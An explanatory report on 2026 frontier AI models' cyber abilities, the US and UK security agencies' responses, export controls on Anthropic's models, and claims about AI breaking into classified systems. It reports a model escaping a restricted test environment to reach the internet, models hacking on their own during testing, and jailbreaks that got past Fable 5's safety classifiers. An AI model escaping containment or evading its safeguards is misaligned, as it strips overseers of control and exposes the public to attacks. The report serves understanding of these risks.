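# AI developers as a national security concern: the risk to defence systems and the internet, and governments' powers to respond

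## The models, agencies and events behind the dispute

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write programs, and those that read code well can also search it for security flaws. During 2026 the best models became so good at this that officials in the United States and allied countries warned of break-ins to defence systems and disruption across large parts of the internet. The US government tried to shut the San Francisco developer Anthropic out of defence supply and set up voluntary testing of new models before release. For 18 days in June, it also used export-control law against Anthropic's newest models.

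Nearly everyone who has described these events has a stake in them. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI sell the models they warn about, and the agencies are defending their own decisions. Claims about what a model can do usually come first from the company that built it.

### Security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. A hotel lock that opens for any card pushed in upside down has this kind of flaw. A flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about, or has not yet fixed, is called a zero-day because the manufacturer has had no days to repair it. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to get in, such as the upside-down card. Attackers often need several flaws in a row, as a hotel thief might need to get through the street door, then the room door, then the safe. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is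 an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein calls these sequences exploit chains and quotes a technologist, Sarosh Nagar, who said that Anthropic's spring 2026 model could build them with more autonomy than earlier models had shown.

A software fix has to be installed on every affected machine, and the time between a flaw becoming known and its repair on those machines is called the patch gap. In a letter of 17 November, senators writing for the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) warned that testing and installing fixes across interconnected systems can take weeks or months and may interrupt essential services. One of their examples was PHP, software that runs millions of websites. In October AI found serious flaws that had been in PHP for decades, and governments and companies took their own sites offline to repair them.

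Hurried repairs can themselves cause failures. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* (2026) quotes the security writer Nicole Perlroth, who listed four failures between 12 and 17 November: at Microsoft, in US air traffic, at large banks and on a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out a cyberattack and attributed much of the trouble to patching. AI's role is less certain. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found a public link to an AI-discovered flaw only in the NSA case, and The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a report that it is still unknown whether a person or a model found that flaw.

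A red-team test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. AI companies also use the term for tests in which people try to get past the safeguards on a model itself. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do something its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one particular behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks.

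One of the main safeguards is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Just as a strict spam filter also catches legitimate mail, a strict classifier also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic chose a strict setting for its June models, knowing that it would block many of them.

Safeguards of this kind depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models and let customers send requests, so they can withdraw access at any time. Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba with its Qwen models, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, and people who run them can leave out the classifiers.

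### Mythos, Fable and their successors

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan for eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. By the company's account, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with almost no human steering. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the problem. In Linux,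 which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

The maintainers have repaired those three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints and promised details once fixes existed, so outsiders could not verify the larger number. Goldstein says 99 per cent were still undefended on the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* records two early responses from security specialists. Bruce Schneier called the launch largely a publicity exercise, but added that the people alarmed by its implications were right. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.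 This weakens the claim that only Mythos could have found the flaw, but has less bearing on Anthropic's account that the model also wrote a working exploit for it.

On 9 June Anthropic released the next generation, which The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, described as one model shipped as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the public. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on its answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic rated it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and priced it at less than half as much.

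The public product therefore contained abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general sale in April, and it relied on safeguards to keep customers from using them. Anthropic had fairly good evidence for a launch that these safeguards were strong. Outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the British government's testers made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models because Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirmed.

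Test results from that spring are a poor guide to what models can do now. Anthropic has replaced the June models twice. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers version 5.1, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Both versions kept the split between a public form with safeguards and a form for vetted users. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and warned that it was skilled at breaking security, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's model for the hardest projects. As of December 2026, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the reference points for cyber ability.

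Both companies publish scores. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic test built on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Such a test shows how much a model would catch, but not how much of it would be new. Better evidence on new discoveries comes from Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, where an engineer who works with Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of version 5.1.

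OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit software flaws as well as find them. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5 per cent of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold on OpenAI's own scale of cyber risk, and that OpenAI tightened its default restrictions in response. No model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

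The UK government's AI Security Institute has since run its own test of the two Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, completed none. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error started the models further inside the network than the institute had intended, though without login credentials. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get in.

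### The agencies

Five US bodies and two British ones recur throughout the dispute.

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect classified networks; it had access to Mythos Preview from the start.
- US Cyber Command is the military command that defends the Pentagon's networks and carries out operations against foreign ones.
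- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and hospitals to protect themselves; it has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the second Trump administration, as Mother Jones reported.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and decides who needs a licence.
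- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models and their safeguards, including those of Fable 5 in June.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before release, and has no power to block them.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations and helps them through serious incidents.

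### Dangerous product or distrusted supplier

A government may treat an AI developer as a security concern because its product is dangerous in the wrong hands. Officials then care about who has access and want the developer to be able to cut off users. A government may also distrust the developer as a supplier and want one that cannot cut off the government's own access, for fear that the company will refuse a task, alter the product or switch it off when soldiers need it.

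The US government treated Anthropic in both ways within four months, starting with a dispute over supply. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier might endanger government systems, and it bars the supplier from certain contracts. In March a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.

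In late April an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 organisations to 120. The official cited the risk of misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the added organisations without slowing the government's use. The Next Web reported that the White House was at the same time preparing an action that would let agencies work around the Pentagon's designation and adopt the model.

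The two concerns came into conflict in June. A presidential memorandum on national security, issued three days after the 2 June order on voluntary testing, told agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system on which US missions depend. A week later the export order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign user, including allied governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington had compelled a company to do to US allies what the memorandum was meant to stop companies doing to the United States. The two documents are consistent only if the US government alone should decide when access to a model is cut off.

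### Timeline, February to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February–March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk. | The Next Web |
| March | A federal court in California grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction. | The Next Web |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations. | Anthropic |
| 2 June | The White House publishes an executive order setting up voluntary federal testing. | Just Security |
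| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users. | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to both models; Anthropic suspends them for all users. | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. | Axios |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra. | Fadilpašić |
| October | AI uncovers decades-old flaws in PHP; governments and companies take websites offline to repair them. | Senate Commerce Committee |
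| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models follow within days. | Anthropic, Infobae |
| 12–17 November | Outages hit Microsoft, US air traffic, large banks and an NSA network. | NDTV |
| December | The UK's AISI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed its hardest simulated network in all 12 runs. | Mathur |

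## Why officials regard frontier models as a security threat

### The warnings of March and April 2026

The public first heard the fear that frontier models are dangerous products from unnamed sources, before any agency expressed it officially. On 29 March 2026, nine days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* reported that the company was privately warning senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The article also cited an unnamed person briefed on the coming models, who thought such an attack could happen in 2026. Fortune magazine had obtained an unpublished blog post in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders.

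According to Axios, the danger is that AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, let a criminal gang or spy agency attack more targets than its skilled staff have time for. An attacker who wants more agents only has to pay for more computing power. Anthropic had already disclosed in late 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used agents against about 30 targets, with the agents doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The private warning, the blog post and this example all came from Anthropic, so the public case in March relied largely on information from the company that was about to launch the product.

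On 8 April, the day after the launch, Axios (2026) published a stronger version of the claim in a column by Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, and Mike Allen. They called Mythos the first model that officials believed could bring down a Fortune 100 company, one of the hundred largest in the United States. The officials also thought it capable of "crippling swaths of the internet or penetrating vital national defense systems". VandeHei and Allen did not say how much of the internet or which defence systems the officials had in mind.

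Every official in the column is anonymous. VandeHei and Allen described their sources as government and private-sector officials "briefed on Mythos", which does not mean they had used the model. One source, close to the Pentagon, feared that an enemy could use cyberattacks to reach Americans at home in a way that it could not or would not with conventional weapons. The only person quoted by name on the model was Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, and he spoke about how the industry should release them. The technical evidence also came from Anthropic. During a test, the model had broken out of a restricted environment and gained broad access to the internet. This was a serious containment failure, but it did not involve a defence network or a large company's systems. The column is good evidence that people in government were alarmed, but it offers little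 support for their fears.

Several former officials spoke on the record before Mythos appeared. In February, former defence secretary Leon Panetta said in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI tools would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale would come, but did not know whether it was one year away or five. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expected an attacker to strike only a few targets or a single industry, reasoning that it would make no sense to use up the best methods on everything at once. Paul Nakasone, a former head of both the NSA and Cyber Command, raised the possibility that a state that had already broken into food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage by losing control of its own AI agent.

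### The Five Eyes statement

The first joint warning signed by named officials came on 22 June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The signatories were six heads of cyber security agencies, two of them American. They wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that they expected frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and to transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

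The agencies' sentence does not make clear what would happen within months. In context, it seems to mean that models would exceed industry's expectations. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it as a forecast that the general public would have access to advanced hacking abilities within the year. The agencies did not write that, although they did say that AI lowers barriers for attackers and that adversaries were already using it.

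They listed five weaknesses:

- systems connected to the internet without need;
- slow installation of fixes, above all on operational systems with long update cycles;
- old products that their makers no longer support;
- loose control over who can log in to what;
- the lack of a tested plan for a break-in.

The agencies advised correcting each of these and using AI to find one's own flaws before somebody else does. They conceded that "these actions are not new".

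The agencies gave no technical detail, and their statement includes no model names, test results, incidents or probabilities. Raphael Satter of Reuters called it "light on details", and CyberScoop noted that the agencies cited no classified sources. They were addressing boards and executives rather than engineers, which explains some of the omissions, but outsiders still have nothing to check. CISA's actions that month are better evidence of how seriously it took the threat. Satter also reported that it cut the time federal agencies have to deal with serious flaws to three days and cited AI as the reason.

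### What legislators took from private briefings

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May that the NSA must have early access to the most capable hacking tools. "It would be insane not to do that," he said, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He treated these tools as an asset for American spies as much as a danger, and also wanted the government to stop damaging its relationship with Anthropic.

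Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, watched Anthropic demonstrate its Mythos model to the committee in May. Anthropic's staff told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts, he recalled in a committee release, "and it then went and did it". The model also repaired the flaw. In that account he did not say how well defended the bank was or whether it was a simulation. He worried most about water and power plants, where an intruder could shut a pipeline or change the amount of chlorine in drinking water.

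In July, members of that committee and of the House Select Committee on China played a closed war game in which China had Mythos-level AI. An AI agent simulated attacks on ports, freight railways and utilities, and the members responded as US officials. Michael McCaul, who led the members, said afterwards that China "is no longer months behind us", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Such a war game trains people to respond to attacks, but it cannot show that the attacks would work, because the designers decide in advance that they succeed.

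### Official warnings from September to December

On 11 September, Garbarino issued a report on potential AI-driven attacks (Billy House, *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*, 2026). On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he blamed flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long rather than new methods of attack. Attackers could now find and exploit those flaws on a vast scale, he said.

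The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals would use AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure, locking victims' data and demanding payment, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reported. The NCSC's report said Russian hackers were already retraining open-weight models for their own intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

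The NCSC's language has hardened. In May 2025 it saw a "realistic possibility" that AI would make critical systems more vulnerable within two or three years, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*. By June 2026 it thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The two forecasts concern different events, so comparing them does not measure a rise in risk. Both are much more modest than the claims in the April column, because the NCSC was predicting more attacks of familiar kinds.

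On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in encryption methods now in use, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The same day the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The two messages are compatible because adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. A secret that must last for many years therefore needs better protection now, even if nobody can break the encryption today. The three bodies also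 expected criminals and US adversaries to acquire these AI capabilities, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reported.

House Democrats had a different worry, that models could carry out hacks on their own, without a hostile user. They planned to investigate AI companies whose models had done this during testing, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). A House subcommittee has scheduled a hearing for 10 December, titled *Not If, But When*, on the country's readiness for a major incident.

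### The argument step by step

Most of these warnings rely on the same series of steps. Some of the steps were already documented in 2026, and others are predictions.

| Step | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws becomes cheap. | Observed |
| Exploits follow faster. | Observed in individual cases |
| Attackers make many attempts at once. | Observed |
| Less skilled attackers gain state-level means. | Observed for routine break-ins; a forecast for damage on the scale a state could do |
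| Owners repair old systems slowly. | Observed, and true long before AI |
| Together these lead to a national disaster. | Forecast |

Until recently, skilled researchers needed months to find a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, Representative Andy Ogles told a hearing on 4 June, according to Hendrix's transcript, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Figures since then support him. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* reports that Google's threat analysts found AI had doubled the monthly rate of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities during 2026. In October Microsoft issued its largest update ever to fix more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with help from Claude. Because these figures count flaws that were made public, often so that the maker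 could fix them, they show that flaws have become easier for everyone to find but don't show that attackers are ahead.

In independent tests, Britain's AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* concluded that the danger was real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

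The evidence on how quickly attackers can exploit flaws is more limited. After hackers disabled refrigerators in French supermarkets in October, researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to build working exploits against the same systems. The Center for AI Safety reports that this took 28 minutes and about $6 of computing. Nobody has confirmed that the hackers used AI. When the PHP flaws became public that month, the network company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit them. Most may have failed, but they show how soon attackers can start. The NCSC had put the time from discovery to attack at days in 2025 and thought AI could reduce it to hours.

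Attacks on many targets at once are well documented. Reuters reported on 19 October that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Reuters later surveyed 16 technology, insurance and security firms, and most reported a sharp rise in breaches in October, with many putting the increase at 30 to 100 per cent. Guy Segal, head of the Israeli firm Sygnia, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. Security firms gain from public alarm, but they lose money when they refuse customers, which makes Segal's claim more believable.

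In the same survey, however, Sophos and Huntress saw no more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7 counted 41 per cent more attacks but no increase in critical ones, according to LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026).

The weakest part of the officials' case is the claim that amateurs now have the means of a state. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a Chinese-made AI hacking tool that lets criminals "with minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Some users gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to the FBI advisory as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected In Cyber Mayhem Of CIA, FBI Systems* (2026). So unskilled people can now do serious harm, but Wilson, in *What happened in Black October?*, sees no radical change so far in how much damage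 hackers can inflict. October's largest theft, $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is widely blamed on an established North Korean group.

That could change soon. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. That period began in October 2026 and ends in October 2027, counting from the April announcement. CyberScoop reports that open-weight models usually trail the leading companies by six to eight months.

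Flaws in infrastructure are already slow to repair. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that fixing a device that helps run a cargo ship or a mobile phone mast is harder than updating an office computer. Garbarino noted that many water and power systems were not designed to be digital, and that some of their flaws may be impossible to fix. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, wrote in Fortune (2026) that some of these services are run by state and local agencies with too little money to modernise them.

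### An illustration of the patch gap

A hypothetical example shows how faster exploits increase the risk from slow repairs. Suppose a software maker announces a flaw and releases the fix on the same day, and a water company takes 30 days to install it. If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit, the company is exposed for 30 − 20 = 10 days. If AI cuts the building time to 1 day, the company is exposed for 30 − 1 = 29 days, nearly three times as long, even though it installs the fix as quickly as before. If the number of flaws also doubles from one to two, the exposure times add up to 2 × 29 = 58 days, compared with the original 10.

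Attackers gain little by speeding up further, since even an instant exploit would add only one day of exposure per flaw. The length of exposure then depends almost entirely on how fast the company patches its machines. If it met CISA's three-day limit for federal agencies, it would be exposed for two days. This calculation excludes zero-days that attackers discover first, because exposure to those starts before a fix exists.

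### Why officials may overstate or understate the threat

Many officials know these models only from what the developers tell them. Two sources told Axios that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview in April, although Anthropic had briefed the agency (*CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves gave classified briefings to House committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Qualifications can get lost when information passes from engineers to legislators. This may have happened with Senator Mark Warner's claim about classified systems, which an unnamed source quoted in Capacity later narrowed.

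AI developers have mixed incentives when describing the risks of their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about risks when so much money and power are at stake, which would lead them to play risks down. Critics suspect that AI leaders instead stoke fear to get regulation that suits them. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports both views.

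Budgets also give officials reasons to stress or play down the threat. Representatives Don Bacon and James Walkinshaw cited the AI threat when they called for Congress to rebuild CISA, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Ten days before the NCSC published its warning, British ministers announced £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield", £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities and £120 million for AISI. An agency that wants to keep such money has a reason to stress the danger. The Trump administration has the opposite incentive, because it proposed cutting hundreds of millions of dollars from CISA and those cuts look worse the more serious the threat is.

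Secrecy makes all of this hard to correct. If the NSA published its best evidence, it would show adversaries where American systems are weak, and in December the agencies did not identify the encryption methods affected. The NSA is better informed than most because it has tested Mythos itself. But its work also includes breaking into foreign networks, so it has a reason to keep quiet about flaws it hopes to use.

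## Whether a model can break into defence systems

The best-known evidence that a frontier model can defeat military security is a remark by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, but the British government's experiments on simulated networks are now better evidence of what models can do. On 11 June 2026, Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that this took hours rather than weeks. His source, he said, was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The remark was based on a real test, but a US official later gave a much narrower account of that test.

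### From a hearing to a viral post

Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he made the remark at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned witnesses there about chip sales to China and the debts of AI companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Rudd was not one of the witnesses she questioned. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. To support that policy, he repeated a technical finding second-hand, from a conversation nobody else has described on the record.

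The remark reached a wider audience on 14 June through The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, an article about the export order. The article used it in one sentence to illustrate how much more powerful AI is than encryption. About a week later, social media users turned that sentence into "NSA confirms a breach", although the NSA had confirmed nothing.

Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor, then wrote on X that the quotation should not be read literally, that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and that he should have added caveats. In a later post he relayed a US official's view that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work was a red-team test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*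 (2026). Joshi said Rudd did use the "hours, not weeks" wording.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press (AP) the most specific account so far, published in SecurityWeek as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on highly sensitive government systems. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

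Joshi's official and the AP's may be the same person, so the two accounts should not count as independent confirmation. An official also has good reason to play down the result, because it would embarrass the agencies and encourage their adversaries. Still, in both accounts, Mythos was used in an authorised test of some of the government's most sensitive systems, and within hours it had produced something that impressed the head of the NSA.

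The NSA's later conduct fits that smaller claim. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The NSA kept using the model on an "experimental" basis while the Pentagon was banning its maker.

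Some of the corrections introduced new errors. Joshi had only supposed that the testers used other tools under particular conditions, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* stated this as fact and called the conditions "simulated". It also narrowed "our classified systems" to the NSA's systems, though Warner had not said they belonged to the NSA.

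### Which model, and when

Reports disagree about which version of Mythos was involved. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* names Mythos Preview, the April model. VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test* names Mythos 5. The AP wrote only "Mythos".

The dates suggest that the model tested was Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, which would have left only three days for the test, Rudd's conversation with Warner and the hearing. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview by 19 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and both accounts from unnamed officials say the testers got access through Project Glasswing, which began with that model. Mythos 5 is less likely but still possible, because the agencies may have had an early copy. An Anthropic source told The Economist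 that the company had worked with the government on testing before the June release.

Many readers also got the date wrong. Tom's Hardware put the test on 11 June, the day of the hearing, and inferred that it explained the export order of 12 June. The hearing establishes only that the test happened before that day, probably after Project Glasswing started on 7 April. Officials may have known about the result for weeks, so it is a poor explanation for a sudden order, though it could have made them more nervous.

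### What the government has not disclosed

Without a few more facts, nobody outside the government can tell whether the test was alarming or routine.

- Where the testers started. They could have attacked from the internet, from a machine already on the network, or with a valid user's login. An attack from the internet is usually by far the hardest of these.
- Which systems they attacked. "Our" could mean the NSA's, the military's or the whole government's, and "almost all" means little without a total. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post, describes the targets as replicas of classified networks but gives no source. The same post credits Warner with a comparison to encryption that The Economist had made, so it is a weak authority.
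- How much people helped. The Financial Times reported in June that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware. If they or the NSA's own hackers steered the test, the result belongs partly to them.
- What "broke into" meant. It might mean finding a flaw, writing a working exploit for it, getting an ordinary user's access, taking an administrator's control, or reaching secret data. The AP's official confirmed only that the model found flaws.

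Speed alone does not show how much the model helped. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a test in which two people gained initial access to a weapon system in one hour and full control of it in a day. This was years before any language model could have helped them. If Rudd's testers faced similarly weak systems, that weakness may explain the "hours" as much as Mythos's abilities do. Rudd's comparison with weeks suggests that the model made a real difference, but he has not said publicly what the weeks referred to.

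### How defence networks differ from ordinary ones

The main protection for a classified network is separation. The US military keeps its secret networks apart from the internet, and it air-gaps some systems, which means that no cable or radio link connects them to anything outside. An attacker abroad cannot simply send such a network a malicious message.

An air gap is a particular obstacle for AI agents, because they work by trying something, reading the response, and adjusting. Across an air gap they get no response. Somebody has to carry the attack code in, and the code then has to work without further instructions from a large model running elsewhere. A frontier model could help write better attack code, but it could not adjust the attack as it went, which is much of what makes it effective on a connected network.

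Separating classified networks from the internet does not always keep attackers out. In 2008 a USB stick plugged into a US military laptop in the Middle East brought spyware into classified networks, as William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later. Insiders can also bring in malicious code deliberately, or copy secrets and carry them out. Attackers can also go through suppliers. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and thousands of its customers, including US agencies, installed it. A model could make such attacks easier without direct access to a classified network, by finding flaws in commercial software or writing convincing messages to a contractor's staff.

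Old equipment helps attackers. The armed forces keep ships, aircraft and weapons for decades, and the Pentagon still flies aeroplanes designed in the 1950s, as The Philadelphia Inquirer notes. As with water and power plants, repairs to such systems are slow and sometimes impossible. Designers who expected isolation to protect a system may also have given it few internal defences, which would let an intruder move around inside it more easily than in a well-run bank's network.

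Much defence work also takes place outside classified networks. Bases buy electricity and water from civilian utilities, and contractors keep designs on ordinary company systems. Two Chinese hacking campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, got into American communications, water and power networks during the Biden administration, before AI models had today's abilities. An enemy could slow a military deployment by disrupting systems like these, without access to classified files.

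A test that starts inside a network leaves out getting in, which is the hardest part of an attack on a separated network. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model takes over the network in 90 per cent of such tests. Its chance of succeeding from outside is its chance of getting in multiplied by 0.9. The same test result could therefore mean a 45 per cent chance of success from outside if the model gets in half the time, or a 0.9 per cent chance if it gets in once in a hundred attempts.

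Agents that are cheap to run improve an attacker's odds somewhat, because the attacker can keep trying. A hundred independent attempts with a 0.9 per cent chance each would give about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because defenders who notice one can block the next, and repeated attempts don't help if the system has no connection to attack.

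Officials take the possibility seriously. In August the administration told the largest developers that it would review new models to make sure they could not break into classified systems or the communications networks that control nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have also funded tests of whether hostile AI could crack nuclear codes. The government has not published any results from either effort.

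### Britain's tests on simulated networks

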